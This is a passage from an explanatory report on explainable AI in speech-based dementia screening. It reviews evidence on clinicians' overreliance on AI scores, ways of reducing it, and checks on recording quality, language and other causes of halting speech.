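| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 |

In one of the safety studies, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers knew to be wrong. In another, with 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy and did not affect trust. Six studies are too few to settle the question, and Ud Din and colleagues rated most of the 51 studies as having a high risk of bias, largely because they included so few clinicians. But so far, explanations have raised trust more consistently than they have prevented errors.

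#### When explanations helped

Some explanations improve decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate when AI predictions came with explanations than when they didn't, and the benefit was unrelated to their experience. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were most accurate when AI advice came with marks on the image, and those who did not specialise in reading X-rays gained most. All the advice was correct, so this second study can't show whether the marks would help anyone catch an error.

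Researchers also need to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and a heat map. The additional gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a similar pattern. Participants detected far more infections with AI support than with a standard clinical rule, but the type of supporting information made almost no difference. Their sensitivity was 0.60 to 0.62 whether the display showed the AI's general performance, the contribution of each feature or similar cases. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the AI's advice.

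Results from experiments may not hold in a busy clinic. Only one of the low-bias studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review deployed a model in real time, giving 45 emergency physicians AI predictions with heat maps during their normal work. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

#### A warning about agreement between sound and words

An experiment outside medicine suggests that showing clinicians separate results for a patient's voice and words could encourage overreliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs and specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusion from each source.

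The team chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two sources agreed. Participants who could see that the sources agreed followed the AI's advice more often, although the advice was no more likely to be right. Seeing the sources disagree did not change participants' decisions. Written explanations improved participants' accuracy but did not help them detect the AI's errors. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them.

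Agreement between the sound and transcript parts of a speech classifier might be more informative than agreement was for the cars. A developer should check this on held-out speakers before showing the agreement to clinicians. Even when the two parts agree, they could be making the same mistake, for example if the interviewer's speech affected them both.

### Ways to reduce overreliance

One way to reduce overreliance on the score is to have clinicians make their own judgement before they see it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a 2021 experiment in which people often deferred to wrong AI suggestions unless the interface made them stop and think, an approach called cognitive forcing. Mishra and colleagues note that this approach reduces overreliance but takes more effort, which could be a serious drawback in a short appointment.

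Before opening the speech-screening result, the doctor could briefly record whether the consultation alone gave a reason to test the patient's cognition. If the score then changed the doctor's mind, they would note why. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review of a different medical use of AI, recommends recording the first decision, the AI result and the final decision. A clinic could compare these records with later test results to count how many overrides were right and how many were wrong.

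The two safety studies with positive results in Ud Din and colleagues' review both used displays designed to discourage automatic acceptance. One added deliberate friction, and the other presented contrasting explanations, as in a court case. A speech classifier could show the best evidence for impairment beside the best evidence against it. Almost any recording would contain both kinds of evidence, and a clinician who saw them together would be less likely to mistake either for proof.

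Software can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians treating written cases of respiratory failure. Everyone judged three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of withheld ones. The table shows treatment decisions for the conditions where the prediction was withheld or would have been.

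| Measure | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though all of them had confirmed that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by two points among those who had, though the team did not design the study to compare these groups.

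Real software would probably do worse, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. The result matters for speech classifiers that withhold scores for poor recordings, because a doctor might take a missing score as good news unless the message shown in its place gives a clear next step.

### Checking the recording, task and language

*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to medical AI for clinicians, begins with the question of which decision a tool changes. In speech screening, the decision is usually whether to give someone a short cognitive test. If the doctor is unsure about a flag, giving the test is often easier than working out whether the explanation is right. The checks below are most useful when a test is hard to arrange, or when the score is low and the doctor is considering no further testing.

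The doctor should first play the longest pauses in the recording and listen for the interviewer, background noise or faint speech that the software missed. The doctor can also skim the transcript for missing or invented words. Shankar and colleagues found that only three of the 13 speech studies reported the speech recogniser's word error rate, which was between 31% and 34%.

The quality of the input can greatly affect an AI's accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators took ultrasound scans of the same five patients. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the operator. The range is imprecise because there were only five patients, but differences between patients can't explain it. A speech score may likewise change with the microphone, the room and the interviewer's prompts.

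Next, the doctor should check that the developers tested the classifier on the same task and in the same language that the patient used. Ten of the 13 studies in Shankar and colleagues' review used only English.

A second task can help if the developers have validated the combination. When Cui and colleagues trained one model on several datasets and took a majority vote across four tasks, its accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 63.0% for the best single task. Voting did not help when they trained a separate model for each task.

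If the recording, task or language is unsuitable, the doctor should discard the score. Discarding a high score doesn't make the patient low-risk, and the patient still needs a valid test.

### Other causes of slow or halting speech

An explanation may be correct that long pauses raised the score even though the pauses have nothing to do with dementia. The table lists other common causes.

| Possible cause | How it can affect the recording | What the clinician can do |
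|---|---|---|
| Depression | slow speech and delayed answers | ask about mood, and repeat the test after treatment |
| Hearing loss | late starts and misunderstood instructions | check hearing aids, and give written instructions |
| Medication | drowsy speech, or difficulty finding words with drugs such as topiramate | look for recent changes in drugs or doses |
| Second language | more pauses while searching for words | test in the person's strongest language |
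| Little schooling | a narrower vocabulary and less familiarity with tests | compare with people who had similar schooling |
| Parkinson's disease | quiet, indistinct speech and trouble starting | examine movement |
| Stroke | slurred speech or loss of language | ask when it began, and treat a sudden change as an emergency |

Plantinga and colleagues' classifier detected Parkinson's disease from recordings of people describing the Cookie Theft picture, the same kind of recording that many dementia classifiers use. A classifier trained only on healthy people and people with dementia has no category for Parkinson's and could easily mistake its effects on speech for dementia.

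Developers have also built speech classifiers for psychiatric conditions and traumatic brain injury, according to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*. The evidence for depression is harder to interpret. A depression classifier tested on the DAIC-WOZ recordings did as well on the silences alone as on the full recordings, so it may have detected recording conditions instead of slow speech.

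Studies rarely give clinicians the information they need about schooling and language. In Shankar and colleagues' review, the few studies that reported education had averages between 12.1 and 15.3 years. Those studies may include no one comparable to a patient who left school at 14. Shankar and colleagues also call for testing in several languages and in people with other illnesses.

Finding another cause for a patient's pauses or slow speech weakens the evidence for impairment but doesn't show that the patient is healthy. In the earlier logistic regression example, these two features raised the probability from 27% to 57%. If Parkinson's disease explained both, the doctor could remove their contributions and return to 27%. But that is the figure for an average person in the model's data. The model had only those two features, so it would provide no evidence about whether this patient's memory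 had declined.

Several of the alternative explanations for a flag also make cognitive impairment more likely. Parkinson's disease and stroke can both cause dementia, and depression and hearing loss are associated with a higher risk of it. A doctor who finds one of these conditions should still follow up on the flag, using a test that the condition affects less, such as an untimed memory test for someone who speaks slowly.

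### Why false reassurance is harder to catch

A false alarm usually leads to a cognitive test, which gives the clinic a chance to correct the mistake. But a falsely low score may end the investigation, and the mistake may then go unnoticed until the person gets worse.

Doctors would also have to test more people to find each case of impairment among those the program clears than among those it flags. In the earlier calculation for 1,000 patients, based on the Chicago test, roughly three in ten flagged people would be impaired. Of the 573 people cleared, 64, or about one in nine, would have impairment that the program missed.

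The explanation of a low score is difficult to challenge because it mostly lists problems that the software did not find. A doctor can check a reported four-second pause by replaying the recording, and may find that the interviewer was talking. But "no unusual pauses" may be true of someone with a failing memory, so listening again would only confirm it. The same could have been true of the impaired people in PREPARE whose speech resembled that of healthy speakers.

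People are also poor at noticing what an explanation leaves out. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 members of the public to look for errors in AI explanations of moral judgements. They noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details but only 39% of omissions, and 16% reported an error when there was none. They caught fewer errors when the explanation sounded confident or when they agreed with the AI's verdict. Moral judgements are far from medicine, and doctors may be more careful, but a doctor who already thinks a patient seems well could easily accept a fluent report that never mentions memory.

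A low score should therefore never be a reason to skip a test that the doctor would otherwise have ordered because the patient or family noticed a decline. A clinic can also look for missed cases by testing a random sample of people with low scores. If one in nine were impaired, testing 50 would find five or six.
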